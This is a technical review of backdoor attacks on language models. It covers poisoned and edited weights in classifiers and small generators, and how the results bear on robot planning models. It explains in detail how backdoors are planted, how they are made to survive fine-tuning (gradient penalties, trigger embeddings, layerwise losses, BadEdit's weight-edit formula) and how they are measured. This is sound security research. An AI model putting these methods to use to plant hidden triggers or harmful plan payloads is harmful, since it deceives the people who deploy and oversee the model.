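# Backdoors in language models: results on classifiers and small generators, and what they imply for larger planning models

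## What is a backdoor in a language model, and what would count as transfer to a planning model?

A backdoor, or trojan, in a language model is behaviour that someone plants during training, or by editing the model's weights, and that appears only when the input contains a chosen signal, called the trigger. The trigger is often a rare word or a phrase, but it can also be a writing style, a sentence structure or a topic. The triggered behaviour is called the payload, and it may be a wrong label, a fixed text, a slanted answer or a harmful plan. On all other inputs, the model behaves as its owner expects.

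In a small example from *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) trained an open model to name the correct capital city even when the user's question contained a wrong guess. In a fraction of the training examples, Khilar put a short phrase before the question and changed the answer so that the model would learn to agree with the user's guess, right or wrong. The finished models still answered about 88% of ordinary questions correctly, while a working backdoor of this kind makes the model follow the wrong guess nearly every time the phrase appears. The phrase is four tokens long (a token is a word or a piece of one), and the model's vocabulary has 49,152 tokens, so there are roughly 6 × 10¹⁸ possible sequences, too many to find the phrase by blind guessing.

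Jailbreaks and prompt injections can produce the same bad output as a backdoor, but they work on a model that nobody has tampered with. In a jailbreak, a user words a request so that the model breaks rules its developer trained it to keep. In a prompt injection, someone hides instructions in material the model will process, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. Vassilev, in slides for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), classifies poisoning and backdoors as training-time attacks and manipulation of a running model as an inference-time attack. The OECD's summary of the taxonomy from NIST (2025) also lists prompt injection separately from poisoning. A backdoor requires both earlier tampering and a later input that contains the trigger, which has no special effect on an untampered model.

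Poisoning is a broader term than backdooring, because an attacker can corrupt training data without using a trigger. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley et al., 2025) describes an experiment in which 100 to 500 politically slanted answers in the training data were enough to slant a model, and the slant spread beyond those examples. A tester who asks such a model a few political questions has a fair chance of noticing the slant. A backdoored model would pass that test unless the tester happened to use the trigger.

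Attackers also differ in what they control. In data poisoning, the attacker adds altered examples to a training set, and the victim trains the model. In weight poisoning, the attacker changes the model's parameters, by training or by direct editing, and passes on the finished model. The size of a data poisoning attack can be measured by the number of poisoned examples (the poison count) or by their share of the training set (the poisoning rate). If 100 of 10,000 training examples carry the trigger, the poison count is 100 and the poisoning rate is 1%. Adding another 990,000 clean examples leaves the count at 100 but lowers the rate to 0.01%.

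### Classifiers, generators and planners

A classifier gives a text one label from a short fixed list, such as positive or negative for a film review. A generative model writes open text, for which many different outputs would be acceptable. Much of the early backdoor research used BERT for classification and GPT-2 for generation. BERT, an encoder, processes all the words of a passage together, using the context on both sides of each word, and turns the passage into lists of numbers. A small added layer computes a label from those numbers. GPT-2, a decoder, uses the text so far to compute a probability for every possible next token, appends one token, and repeats.

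Both are trained in two phases. In pretraining, the model processes a very large body of text and learns general patterns of language. In fine-tuning, someone trains it further on a smaller set of examples for a particular job. Both phases adjust the model's weights to lower a loss, a number that is large when the model gives the desired output a low probability. Zhao, Jia and colleagues (2024) observe in *A Survey of Recent Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* that backdoor attacks frequently target fine-tuning. This is unsurprising, because the data sets are small and people often take the data, the model or the whole training service from a third party.

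A planning model is a language model whose output is a sequence of actions for a robot or a program to carry out. Given a request for coffee, it might write a plan to walk to the kitchen, find a cup, put the cup under the coffee machine, and switch the machine on. Planning is a form of text generation, but the order of the steps matters, the robot can carry out only certain actions, and it can act without anyone reading the plan first.

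The question of transfer comes from work on robot planners. *Robo-Troj* (Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack on these planners, which was later renamed MuTRAP. It describes earlier backdoor work on language models as aimed at either classification or generators that were "relatively small". Its example for classification is BadEdit, which plants a backdoor by editing weights, and its example for generators is *Spinning Language Models*, which slants the text a model writes. It adds that PPT and TrojFSP, two earlier attacks on lightweight fine-tuning, were both for classification. If there were no other work, concerns about planners would have to rest on results from small generators and from classifiers of text such as film reviews.

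The focus on classifiers and small generators fits older backdoor research but is now out of date. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures in Natural Language Processing Models* (Cheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) found that most attacks targeted text classification, and Fendley and colleagues trace the field's terminology to classification. More recently, *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs* (Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues, 2026) studied backdoors in models of 4 to 32 billion parameters, and most of the payloads were open text.

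The surveys also give conflicting expectations for larger generators, sometimes within the same survey. Zhao and colleagues suggest that open-ended generation is harder to attack than classification, because many outputs are acceptable and the link between trigger and target is harder to learn. Cheng and colleagues give a similar reason for the popularity of classifiers as targets, but add that large scale and skill at following instructions may make models more vulnerable. Both groups offer these only as likely explanations.

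### The general training objective

Mahmoud and colleagues write the attacker's aim as a single quantity to minimise:

$$
\theta^{*} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}\Big[\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{clean}}\big(f_{\theta}(x_c),\, y_c\big) \;+\; \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_{\text{BD}}\big(f_{\theta}(x_b),\, y_b\big)\Big]
$$

Here θ is the model's weights, and f_θ(x) is the model's output on input x. A clean example (x_c, y_c) pairs an ordinary input with its proper output. A triggered example (x_b, y_b) pairs an input containing the trigger with the payload. The two losses measure how far the model is from giving the desired output in each case, 𝔼 is the average over the training data, and "arg min" means the weights that minimize the total. The number λ sets how much the triggered examples count relative to the clean ones.

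With λ at zero, this is ordinary fine-tuning. The clean term maintains the model's normal performance and also trains it to withhold the payload when the trigger is absent. Without the clean term, the easiest way to satisfy the other term might be to deliver the payload on every input.

Papers balance the clean and triggered losses differently. Al Nahian and colleagues average the loss separately over clean and triggered inputs, then add the two averages with equal weight. Cheng and colleagues use sums instead of averages, so the number of poisoned examples sets the balance in place of λ. With 9,900 clean pairs and 100 triggered ones, the clean sum has 99 times as many terms. *Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models* (2023) drops the clean loss and penalises the distance between the new weights and the original ones, on the reasoning that a model whose weights have barely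 changed will behave as before. Backdoors made with this penalty carried over to new wordings of the prompt much better than backdoors made with the triggered loss alone.

The parameters θ don't have to cover the whole model either. Fine-tuning can freeze the original weights and train only a small addition, such as a soft prompt, which is a short list of trained vectors placed before the input. In data poisoning, the victim rather than the attacker carries out the minimisation, unknowingly, by training as usual on a set that contains both kinds of pair.

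### How researchers measure a backdoor

The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of triggered inputs on which the model delivers the payload. Fendley and colleagues put it in a form general enough for any kind of output:

$$
\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} F\big(y_i,\, M(x_i)\big)
$$

M is the backdoored model, x₁ to xₙ are the triggered test inputs, y_i is the proper output for each, and F scores the model's output between 0 (failure) and 1 (success). For a classifier, F is 1 if the label is the one the attacker wanted and 0 otherwise. For open text, the evaluator has to choose what counts as success, so F may be a match with a set phrase or a score for how insulting the text is. Two papers can therefore both report an ASR of 90% but measure different things.

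Clean accuracy is a model's performance on inputs without the trigger. Researchers compare the clean accuracy of a backdoored model with that of a model that has no backdoor. If the backdoor causes a large drop, the model's owner is likely to notice.

ASR needs a comparison of the same kind, as an invented example makes plain. An attacker wants a review classifier to call every triggered review positive. To test it, a researcher takes 200 reviews and adds the trigger. All 200 must be negative to begin with. If half were positive already, a flawless classifier with no backdoor would score 50%, which is why both Cheng and colleagues and *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification* (2025) count only inputs whose true label differs from the attacker's. Suppose the backdoored model calls 190 of the 200 positive, an ASR of 95%. The researcher then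 runs the same 200 triggered reviews through a classifier with no backdoor. What comes out depends heavily on the kind of trigger:

| Trigger | Backdoored model says "positive" | Model with no backdoor says "positive" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| One inserted word | 190 of 200 (95%) | 12 of 200 (6%) | 89 points |
| The whole review rewritten in another style | 190 of 200 (95%) | 160 of 200 (80%) | 15 points |

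The attack success rate is the same in both rows, but in the second, the rewriting alone makes an untampered classifier misclassify reviews most of the time, and the backdoor accounts for a net 30 reviews out of 200.

The second row is close to a real case. Shen, Jiang and colleagues (2022), in *Rethink the Evaluation for Attack Strength of Backdoor Attacks*, ran this check on SST-2, a standard set of film-review sentences. BERT with no backdoor gave the attacker's label to 8.92% of the sentences from a rare-word attack and 25.46% of those from an attack that changed the sentence structure. For an attack that rewrote the sentences in another style, it did so 79% to 85% of the time, and the backdoor added only 6 to 15 points. This was partly because the rewriting produced sentences unlike anything in the training data, and partly because it sometimes changed the real sentiment, so that "positive"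 became the right answer. Shen and colleagues propose reporting the difference in ASR between the backdoored and clean models instead of the ASR alone. They argue that errors that need no tampering with the training belong to a different class of attack, in which the attacker only alters the input.

The false trigger rate measures how specific the backdoor is to its trigger. It is the share of inputs that activate the payload when another word replaces the trigger. If the researcher puts an unrelated word into the 200 negative reviews and the model classifies 140 as positive, the false trigger rate is 70%, and the model has learned something like "any strange word here means positive". The backdoor may still have a high ASR, but users will set it off by accident.

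These measures need care when the output is a plan. Al Nahian and colleagues give partial credit for each payload step that appears. One of their payloads has three steps, and the first two, finding a knife and picking it up, could belong to a harmless plan for chopping vegetables. A planner with no backdoor could get two thirds of the credit on such a task, so comparing against one matters here as well. Their clean accuracy measures only whether harmful steps are absent, so a planner that wrote useless but harmless plans would score 100%. They measure plan quality separately.

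### Three meanings of transfer

Someone who asks whether backdoor results "transfer" to planning models may be asking about a method, a second model, or the same model later on.

**Method transfer** means that the same way of planting a backdoor works on another model that is larger or has another task. For example, a procedure that makes BERT mislabel reviews might also make a model with eight billion parameters write harmful plans. Zhao and colleagues seem to mean something similar when they list "generalizability" across architectures and tasks among the qualities of an effective attack. To show method transfer, a researcher has to carry out the procedure on the planner and report the ASR beside the score of an untampered planner on the same inputs, together with clean accuracy and the false trigger rate. A single success can't separate the effects of size and task, because a planner differs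 from BERT in both. Separating them takes a series of experiments that varies one at a time. The strength of the evidence also depends on how much the researcher had to redesign the procedure and on what the payload was. A fixed list of steps, the same for every request, is close to a label. A harmful plan that fits the user's request is harder to plant, so success with a fixed list does not show that the method can produce one.

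**Inheritance** means that a backdoor in one model appears in a second model that learned from it. Suppose a company has a large model write thousands of household plans and trains a small planner on them. If the large model had a backdoor and the small planner now responds to the same trigger, it has inherited the backdoor. To show this, a researcher has to compare the planner with a control trained the same way on plans from a clean large model. The researcher also has to check whether any of the backdoored model's plans contained both the trigger and the payload. If some did, ordinary data poisoning is enough to explain the result.

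**Persistence** means that a backdoor survives later clean training of the same model. A robot maker might download a backdoored general model, fine-tune it on clean examples of its own tasks, and find that the trigger still works. Some of the literature calls this transfer too, as in the title *Backdoor Pre-trained Models Can Transfer to All* (2021). Fendley and colleagues define persistence as the ASR after the later training. Interpreting that number also requires knowing the ASR before the training, how long the training was, and how close its data came to the trigger. If the task changes, the original payload may have no obvious counterpart in the new task, as with the label "positive" and a plan for making coffee. The researcher must then say in advance what the planner would have to do to show that the backdoor survived.

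Evidence for one of these is weak evidence for the others. For example, a method for inserting backdoors might work on every planner tested, but a few hours of fine-tuning on clean data might still remove them.

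## How are backdoors planted in text classifiers?

The simplest way to plant a backdoor in a text classifier is to put mislabelled examples in its training data. Dai and Chen (2019) did this to a classifier of film reviews in *A backdoor attack against LSTM-based text classification systems*. The classifier was an LSTM (long short-term memory network), a standard model for text before BERT. An LSTM reads a text one word at a time and keeps a running summary, using trained gates to control what enters and leaves it. A small final layer turns the summary into a label.

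An attacker can plant a backdoor through data poisoning without knowing anything about the model's structure or training algorithm. The attacker takes some negative reviews, inserts the same harmless-looking sentence at a random place in each, and changes their labels to positive.

The poisoned reviews still read as negative, so what the model learns from the other reviews doesn't predict their false labels. Only the inserted sentence is common to the poisoned reviews and absent from the correctly labelled ones. The model can lower its loss by giving that sentence enough weight to override the rest of the review. Because the sentence's position varies, the model also learns to respond to it anywhere in a review. But the data doesn't teach the model how much of the sentence must be present, and Dai and Chen did not measure a false trigger rate.

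The training set had 10,000 reviews. With 50 of them poisoned, the attack success rate was 58% for a five-word trigger and 78% for a fifteen-word one. With 100 poisoned, the rates were 82% and 95%, and with 300 or more, the rate was above 98% for every trigger length. Clean accuracy stayed between 83.5% and 84.4%, compared with 84.5% for a model with no backdoor. Dai and Chen do not report how often the untampered model classified triggered reviews as positive. That model misclassified about 15% of ordinary reviews, so ordinary errors may account for part of the 58%, but they can't explain the 95%.

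A later defence, *Backdoor Keyword Identification*, relies on the trigger's effect on the running summary. *Mitigating backdoor attacks in LSTM-based Text Classification Systems by Backdoor Keyword Identification* (2020) uses changes in the LSTM's internal neurons to find poisoned examples and remove them from the training data.

### Backdoors that have to survive fine-tuning

People who use BERT usually download pretrained weights and fine-tune them on their own examples. In *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020) asked whether an attacker could publish weights with a backdoor that still works after fine-tuning. They assumed that the attacker does not know the victim's training settings, but has either the victim's data set or a similar one from another source.

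The victim's examples contain no triggers, so fine-tuning does nothing to maintain the backdoor. It does change the weights that the backdoor depends on, and may overwrite them. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Kurita and colleagues analyse it by looking at the victim's first training step. Let L_P be the loss on triggered examples, which is low when the backdoor works, and L_FT the victim's loss on clean examples. The victim moves the weights θ a small distance, set by the learning rate η, in the direction that lowers L_FT. The effect on the backdoor is approximately

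$$
\mathcal{L}_P\big(\theta-\eta\nabla\mathcal{L}_{FT}(\theta)\big)-\mathcal{L}_P(\theta)\;\approx\;-\eta\,\nabla\mathcal{L}_P(\theta)^{\top}\nabla\mathcal{L}_{FT}(\theta)
$$

The gradients ∇L_P and ∇L_FT show how each loss changes as each weight changes. If their product is negative, a step that helps the victim's task damages the backdoor. Take a model with only two weights, where ∇L_P is (1, 0) and ∇L_FT is (−2, 1). The product is −2, and a step with η = 0.01 raises the backdoor loss by about 0.02. The attacker therefore trains with a penalty on negative products:

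$$
\mathcal{L}_P(\theta)+\lambda\,\max\!\big(0,\,-\nabla\mathcal{L}_P(\theta)^{\top}\nabla\mathcal{L}_{FT}(\theta)\big)
$$

Here λ sets the strength of the penalty. The attacker looks for weights at which the backdoor works and the victim's first fine-tuning steps will not undo it. The approximation holds only for small steps near the starting point, so the backdoor is not guaranteed to survive fine-tuning that runs longer or takes larger steps.

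Kurita and colleagues also change the word embeddings, the vectors that a model looks up for each word. Before the poisoned training begins, the attacker replaces the embedding of a rare trigger word with an average of the embeddings of words that already indicate the target label, such as words of praise for a positive label. The model's later layers then process the trigger like a positive word from the start of training. A rare word is also unlikely to appear in the victim's data, and fine-tuning hardly changes the embedding of a word that is absent from that data.

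These are the results on SST-2 when the attacker has the victim's data set:

| Method | ASR after gentle fine-tuning | ASR after harsher fine-tuning | Clean accuracy after harsher fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| No backdoor | 4.2% | 6.3% | 90.9% |
| Plain poisoning | 100% | 39.5% | 89.5% |
| Gradient penalty | 100% | 50.5% | 90.2% |
| Gradient penalty and new embeddings | 100% | 63.1% | 90.7% |

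Kurita and colleagues measured all of these rates after the victim's fine-tuning and report none from before it, so the table can't show how much of the backdoor gentle fine-tuning removed. It does show how much more was removed by harsher fine-tuning, which used a higher learning rate and smaller batches (the groups of examples behind each training step). The higher learning rate caused nearly all of the additional removal. Raising it alone cut the ASR of the full method from 100% to 65%, while smaller batches alone left it at 99.7%.

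Under gentle fine-tuning, the gradient penalty did not raise the attack success rate (ASR) above that of plain poisoning when the attacker had the victim's data. When the attacker had to use IMDb, a set of longer film reviews, as a substitute, plain poisoning reached an ASR of 14.5% and the gradient penalty reached 99.8%. With Yelp or Amazon reviews as the substitute, however, plain poisoning reached 100%.

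In *Hidden Killer*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2021) come closer to comparing backdoors before and after fine-tuning. They tested BERT right after poisoning and again after further training on clean SST-2 data. The attack success rate fell from 100% to 99.9% for rare-word triggers, from 100% to 99.7% for an inserted sentence, and from 98.2% to 91.5% for a trigger based on sentence structure. The last comparison isn't quite fair because they poisoned 20% of the data for the immediate test and 30% for the model they then trained on clean data. With equal rates, the drop might have been larger.

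Li, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Backdoor Attacks on Pre-trained Models by Layerwise Weight Poisoning*, attribute the forgetting to where the backdoor sits. The standard version of BERT has 12 layers, and each layer processes the output of the one below. Attackers usually compute the loss from the top layer's output, so the backdoor ends up mainly in the upper layers. These are also the layers that the victim's fine-tuning changes most. Li and colleagues instead applied a shared classifier F to the output of every layer and added up the losses:

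$$
\mathcal{L}=\sum_i\Big[\mathcal{L}_P\big(F(\hat{h}_i),\,y_T\big)+\mathcal{L}_{FT}\big(F(h_i),\,y\big)\Big]
$$

Here, h_i and ĥ_i are the vectors for a clean text and a triggered text at layer i, y is the true label, and y_T is the attacker's label. (The paper's printed equation swaps the two vectors, but this version follows the paper's definitions.) The lower layers, which fine-tuning changes less, now have to react to the trigger too.

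Li and colleagues then fine-tuned on SST-2 with a learning rate five times the one used for poisoning. The attack success rate was 12.0% for plain poisoning, 18.0% for Kurita's gradient penalty and 56.5% for the layer-by-layer method, compared with 8.9% for a model with no backdoor. When they examined the layers separately, the lower ones still responded to the trigger, and the effect faded only near the top, as their explanation predicts.

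The gain over earlier work is probably smaller than these numbers suggest, because Li and colleagues left out Kurita's embedding change. The new method also had lower clean accuracy, at 89.5% compared with 91.0% for the gradient penalty. In one test on spam, it did slightly worse than plain poisoning, at 81.2% compared with 82.1%. When the attacker poisoned the model with SST-2 sentences and the victim fine-tuned it on the much longer IMDb reviews, one trigger produced an attack success rate of only 15.0%. Ten triggers in the same review raised it to 55.7%.

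### What each kind of trigger demands of the model

A rare word is the easiest trigger to learn because the model only has to recognise one item in its vocabulary, and few clean examples pair it with a conflicting label. An inserted sentence consists of common words, so the model has to respond to their combination, although it gets several clues at once. A syntactic trigger is more abstract because the attacker rewrites each poisoned text to have a chosen sentence structure, for instance by turning every statement into a question, while the wording varies.

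Qi and colleagues compared all three on SST-2, with an LSTM that processes the text in both directions and with BERT tested straight after poisoning:

| Trigger | What the model has to detect | ASR on the LSTM | ASR on BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare word | One unusual token | 94.1% | 100% |
| Inserted sentence | A fixed sequence of common words | 98.8% | 100% |
| Sentence structure | A grammatical pattern in changing words | 93.1% | 98.2% |

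The differences are small, but the syntactic trigger needed a 20% poisoning rate, while Dai and Chen reached 95% at a 1% rate with a long sentence on a different data set. The 98.2% also overstates the backdoor's effect, since Shen and colleagues found that untampered BERT gave the attacker's label to about a quarter of such sentences. *Large Language Models are Good Attackers* (2024), which works on word triggers, likewise describes syntax and style as less effective than words.

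The attack also works better when the structure is rare in ordinary text. When Qi and colleagues used a structure found in 32% of the training sentences, the ASR was 88.9% and clean accuracy was 86.6%. With a structure found in 0.01% of them, the ASR was 96.9% and clean accuracy was 90.4%. Ordinary sentences with a common structure carry their true labels, so they contradict the poisoned examples.

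Qi and colleagues suspected that BERT learns a syntactic backdoor more easily than the LSTM because it represents grammar better. To test this, they froze each backdoored model and trained a separate classifier to detect the trigger structure from the model's internal vectors. The classifier's accuracy was 78.4% for the LSTM, 96.6% for BERT, and 93.2% for BERT after clean fine-tuning. The attack success rates (ASRs) were 93.1%, 98.2% and 91.5%, respectively. Qi and colleagues conclude that the classifier's accuracy tracks the ASR and that more powerful models might be more vulnerable. But the LSTM had the lowest accuracy and a higher ASR than the fine-tuned BERT, so these three models are weak support for a general claim about more powerful models.

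A trigger can also require two words together. Li and colleagues trained BERT to deliver the payload when both words appeared and to answer correctly when only one did. On SST-2, after the harsh fine-tuning, the ASR was 54.5%, close to the 56.5% for a single-word trigger. The examples with only one of the words teach the model what should not activate the backdoor, which Dai and Chen's training data did not do.

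These attacks are several years old, but researchers still use them to test defences. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) tests against syntactic and style triggers, and *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) tests against triggers based on rare words, a fixed phrase and syntax.

The attacks described so far give poisoned examples a false label, which someone checking the data might notice. Labelling the poisoned examples correctly avoids this but makes the trigger harder for the model to learn. If an attacker adds a trigger only to reviews that are already positive, the model can predict the label from the rest of each review, so training puts little pressure on it to learn the trigger. *Kallima* (Chen, 2022) presents a framework for this kind of attack, which modifies examples that already belong to the target class.

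Gan, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Triggerless Backdoor Attack for NLP Tasks with Clean Labels*, designed an attack that needs no trigger. The attacker chooses one test sentence in advance for the classifier to mislabel. BERT represents each sentence as a vector, and a classifier tends to give nearby vectors the same label. The attacker therefore adds correctly labelled sentences from the target class to the training data, choosing ones whose vectors are close to that of the test sentence. After training, the classifier puts the test sentence in the target class. On SST-2, about 40 added sentences were enough for an ASR near 100%.

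Despite the title, this is not a backdoor in the sense used here, because the attacker has no signal to add to other inputs. The ASR here is the share of 300 separate attempts that succeeded, rather than the share of triggered inputs that succeeded on one model. Gan and colleagues also froze BERT and trained only the layers on top, so the sentence vectors did not change during the poisoned training. If a victim fine-tuned all of BERT, the vectors would change and the attack might work less well.

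### Are newer classifiers easier to backdoor?

*Injecting Bias into Text Classification Models using Backdoor Attacks* (Yavuz and Gursoy, 2024) compares older and newer classifiers under the same attack. The attack inserts a phrase praising a male actor into training reviews and labels those reviews negative, so that the model associates such praise with negative reviews.

Their oldest method, Doc2Vec, turns a whole document into one vector, and a conventional classifier then assigns the label. They also trained an LSTM from scratch and fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa, a version of BERT with an improved pretraining procedure. The ASRs below are for one trigger phrase on IMDb and on SST, the set of single sentences from which SST-2 comes:

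| Poisoning rate | Doc2Vec with logistic regression, IMDb | LSTM, IMDb | BERT, IMDb | RoBERTa, IMDb | LSTM, SST | BERT, SST | RoBERTa, SST |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 3% | 6% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 5% | 42% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 10% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 15% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 100% |

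Yavuz and Gursoy conclude that modern, more complex models are more vulnerable to backdoors. BERT fits this pattern on both data sets, since it learned the backdoor at the lowest poisoning rate tested. RoBERTa fits it only on SST, because on IMDb it needed a 3% poisoning rate, the same as the LSTM.

The jumps from 0% to 100% may partly reflect a small test set. Nearly all the success rates in the paper are multiples of 1/33, which suggests about 33 test inputs. A perfect score on 33 inputs is compatible with a true rate a little above 90%. The choice of phrase also affected the older models. At a 5% poisoning rate on IMDb, the attack on Doc2Vec with logistic regression succeeded 33% of the time when the phrase contained the most common of four adjectives and 100% of the time when it contained the rarest. Attacks on BERT and RoBERTa reached 100% with all four.

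The newer models differ from the LSTM in size, pretraining and architecture, so this experiment can't show which of these matters. Architecture alone is unlikely to explain why the LSTM failed on SST, since Qi and colleagues backdoored a larger LSTM on the closely related SST-2 at a 20% poisoning rate, and Dai and Chen backdoored one on IMDb at 1%.

Gan and colleagues provide the best evidence on the effect of model size within one architecture. They attacked both the standard BERT and BERT-Large, which has about three times as many parameters. On the larger model, the attack success rate of their triggerless attack rose from 98.0% to 99.1% on SST-2, from 99.0% to 100% on a set of offensive posts, and from 92.8% to 96.7% on news topics. The SST-2 difference is about three more successes in 300 attempts. Kurita's method scored 100% on both models for all three tasks, so it could not have shown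 a higher success rate on the larger one.

That leaves pretraining as the most plausible explanation. A pretrained model already has representations of words and phrases, and it may need only a few examples to link one of them to a label. An LSTM trained from scratch has to learn both the representations and the backdoor from the same data. Dai and Chen's LSTM started from pretrained word vectors, which fits this explanation, but it also had more units than Yavuz and Gursoy's and a different trigger. One could test the explanation directly by training the same transformer with and without pretraining and comparing the poisoning rates at which each learns the backdoor.

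Yavuz and Gursoy also replaced the adjective in the trigger with one that never appeared in the poisoned phrase. On IMDb at a 3% poisoning rate, the LSTM, BERT and RoBERTa still produced the backdoor's target output every time. Yavuz and Gursoy interpret this as evidence of a general bias rather than a memorised phrase. The result is also a 100% false trigger rate for that substitute. The models may have ignored the adjective and learned to respond to the rest of the phrase, which would not require them to learn anything general about male actors.

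### Why classification is an easy setting

Every poisoned example in a label-flipping attack has the same short target. In a classifier with two labels, the decision can come down to one score s(x), with a positive score meaning "positive". Suppose, as a simplification, that the trigger t adds a fixed amount δ to that score:

$$
s(x+t)\approx s(x)+\delta
$$

A review with a score of −3 changes label if δ is greater than 3. A δ large enough to change the label of the most negative review works for all of them, so the model doesn't need to adapt the payload to the content. Labels may be harder to change when the wording is a stronger sign of the true label, which is the explanation Kurita and colleagues suggest for their spam results. Even with the victim's data, their full method changed the label of only 57.8% of spam emails while keeping normal performance. Plain poisoning changed 97.1%,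 but the filter's F1 score on clean email, which combines missed spam and false alarms, fell from 99.0 to 41.0.

A generator usually has a longer target than a classifier. If a payload is 30 tokens long and the model has a 99% chance of producing each token correctly given the ones before, it will write the whole payload about 74% of the time. A generative model of any size avoids this difficulty if it answers with a single label word.

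With two labels, every mistake on a triggered negative review is a success for the attacker, but with more labels, the classifier has to choose the attacker's target label. Gan and colleagues needed more poison for news stories, which had four labels, and suggest that the number of labels and the larger training set both made the attack harder. But Qi and colleagues got the highest ASR for their syntactic attack on the same four news topics, at 99.9% for BERT, so having four labels instead of two doesn't seem to make an attack much harder.

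Success is also easier to measure with classifiers than with open text or plans. Dai and Chen could score 300 triggered reviews for each model by counting labels, without having to judge what counts as the payload.

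## What happens when a large generative model does the classifying?

A generative model can classify a review without the extra output layer that BERT needs. The user puts the review into a prompt, adds a cue such as "Sentiment:", and checks which label word has the highest probability of coming next:

$$
\hat{y}=\arg\max_{y\in Y}\;P_{\theta}\big(w(y)\mid \text{prompt}(x)\big)
$$

Here x is the review, Y is the list of labels, and w(y) is the word that stands for label y. In a zero-shot prompt, the model gets only the review and the cue. In a few-shot prompt, it also gets a few labeled reviews.

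A backdoor in such a model can be as simple as one in BERT, since the trigger only has to make one label word more probable than the other. The attack doesn't use the model's ability to write longer text, such as an essay about the film.

The backdoor may even depend on the particular label word. In *BadEdit*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) planted a backdoor in two generators, GPT2-XL (1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion), with "Negative" as the payload. When they instead used "Bad" as the label word in zero-shot prompts, the attack success rate (ASR) fell from 100% to 61% on GPT2-XL and 58% on GPT-J. Rewording the rest of the prompt lowered the ASR by only about 7 points. Part of the fall with "Bad" may be unrelated to the backdoor, because "Bad" could be a less likely word in that position. Li and colleagues do not report how well the untampered models classify with it.

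### Editing a backdoor into the weights

BadEdit is an attack that poisons a model by editing its weights directly. The attacker has about 15 examples of the target task but no access to the victim's data.

The obvious alternative is to fine-tune the model on poisoned examples. Li and colleagues tried this on GPT2-XL with different amounts of SST-2 data, and also measured the effect on CoQA, an unrelated set of questions about short passages:

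| Examples available | ASR on SST-2 | Relative loss on CoQA | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67,349 | 99.37% | 29.0% | 2.2 hours |
| 1,500 | 97.37% | 26.3% | 0.5 hours |
| 150 | 89.49% | 27.1% | 0.2 hours |
| 15 | 73.65% | 24.9% | 200 seconds |

The losses are relative to the original score. The share of exactly correct answers on CoQA fell from 44.5% to 33.4% with 15 examples and to 31.6% with all of them. Li and colleagues attribute the losses to catastrophic forgetting. But they did not fine-tune a model on clean SST-2 data, so we can't tell from the table how much of the loss comes from the backdoor and how much from fine-tuning on a narrow task. They also conclude that a high ASR takes thousands of examples, although 150 examples gave an ASR of 89%.

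Their own method borrows from research on correcting facts in language models. Each layer of a transformer has an attention part, which moves information between words, and a feed-forward part, which processes the vector for each word separately. Researchers who edit facts treat the feed-forward part as a memory. Its first matrix turns the context into a vector k, the key. Its second matrix, W, turns the key into another vector, the value v = Wk, which makes some next words more likely. For the text "The capital of Peru is", the key represents "capital of Peru" and the value makes "Lima" more likely. To change the fact, researchers change W so that the same key produces a different value.

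One key is enough for a fact because the context is much the same whenever the fact comes up. A trigger has to work in any review. By the time its vector reaches the feed-forward part, attention has mixed in information from the surrounding text, so the same trigger word has one key in a complaint about the plot and another in praise of the acting. An edit that fits only one of these keys may fail on the other. Li and colleagues therefore take a key from each poisoned example and find, for each key, a value that makes the attacker's word as likely as possible. They collect the keys in a matrix K_b and the values in V_b, and look for a change Δ to the weights that minimises

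$$
\big\|(W+\Delta)K-V\big\|^{2}+\big\|(W+\Delta)K_b-V_b\big\|^{2}
$$

K and V are the keys and values that the model already stores. The left-hand term grows when the edit disturbs them, and the right-hand term grows when the triggered keys fail to produce the payload. (The paper prints the two terms without squares, but its solution is the one for squared terms.) Because WK = V before the edit, the left-hand term is simply the size of ΔK, and setting the derivative to zero gives

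$$
\Delta_b = R\,K_b^{\top}\big(C+K_bK_b^{\top}\big)^{-1},\qquad R=V_b-WK_b,\qquad C=KK^{\top}
$$

R is the difference between the values the attacker wants and those the model currently produces. C measures how heavily ordinary text uses each direction in key space, and Li and colleagues estimate it from a sample of Wikipedia text. They spread the change over a few neighbouring layers and add a second update of the same form to keep the model's answers correct on the clean versions of the examples.

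To see what C does, suppose that keys have two numbers and that ordinary text uses the first direction heavily and the second rarely, so that C has 99 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The edit then achieves 1/(99+1), or 1%, of the desired change for a trigger with the key (1, 0), and 1/(1+1), or 50%, for one with the key (0, 1). The formula makes smaller changes for keys that ordinary text uses heavily, which should make common words poor triggers.

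Li and colleagues compared eight triggers on GPT2-XL and found that everyday words worked less reliably than rare words or unusual phrases. On SST-2, the six rare or unusual triggers all had attack success rates above 99%, while the two everyday words reached 87% and 92%. In a weaker version of the edit, the everyday words fell to 6% and 0%, while the other six stayed above 94%.

The full results cover four tasks. The last two columns give the ASR after further training on clean data, which was the whole training set of the task for the two labelling tasks and a general set of instructions and replies for the other two:

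| Task | Untampered GPT2-XL | Edited GPT2-XL | Edited GPT-J | GPT2-XL after clean training | GPT-J after clean training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 0.00% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 89.34% |
| News topics | 0.08% | 99.95% | 100% | 99.91% | 85.13% |
| Facts | 0.09% | 99.84% | 99.97% | 99.92% | 99.85% |
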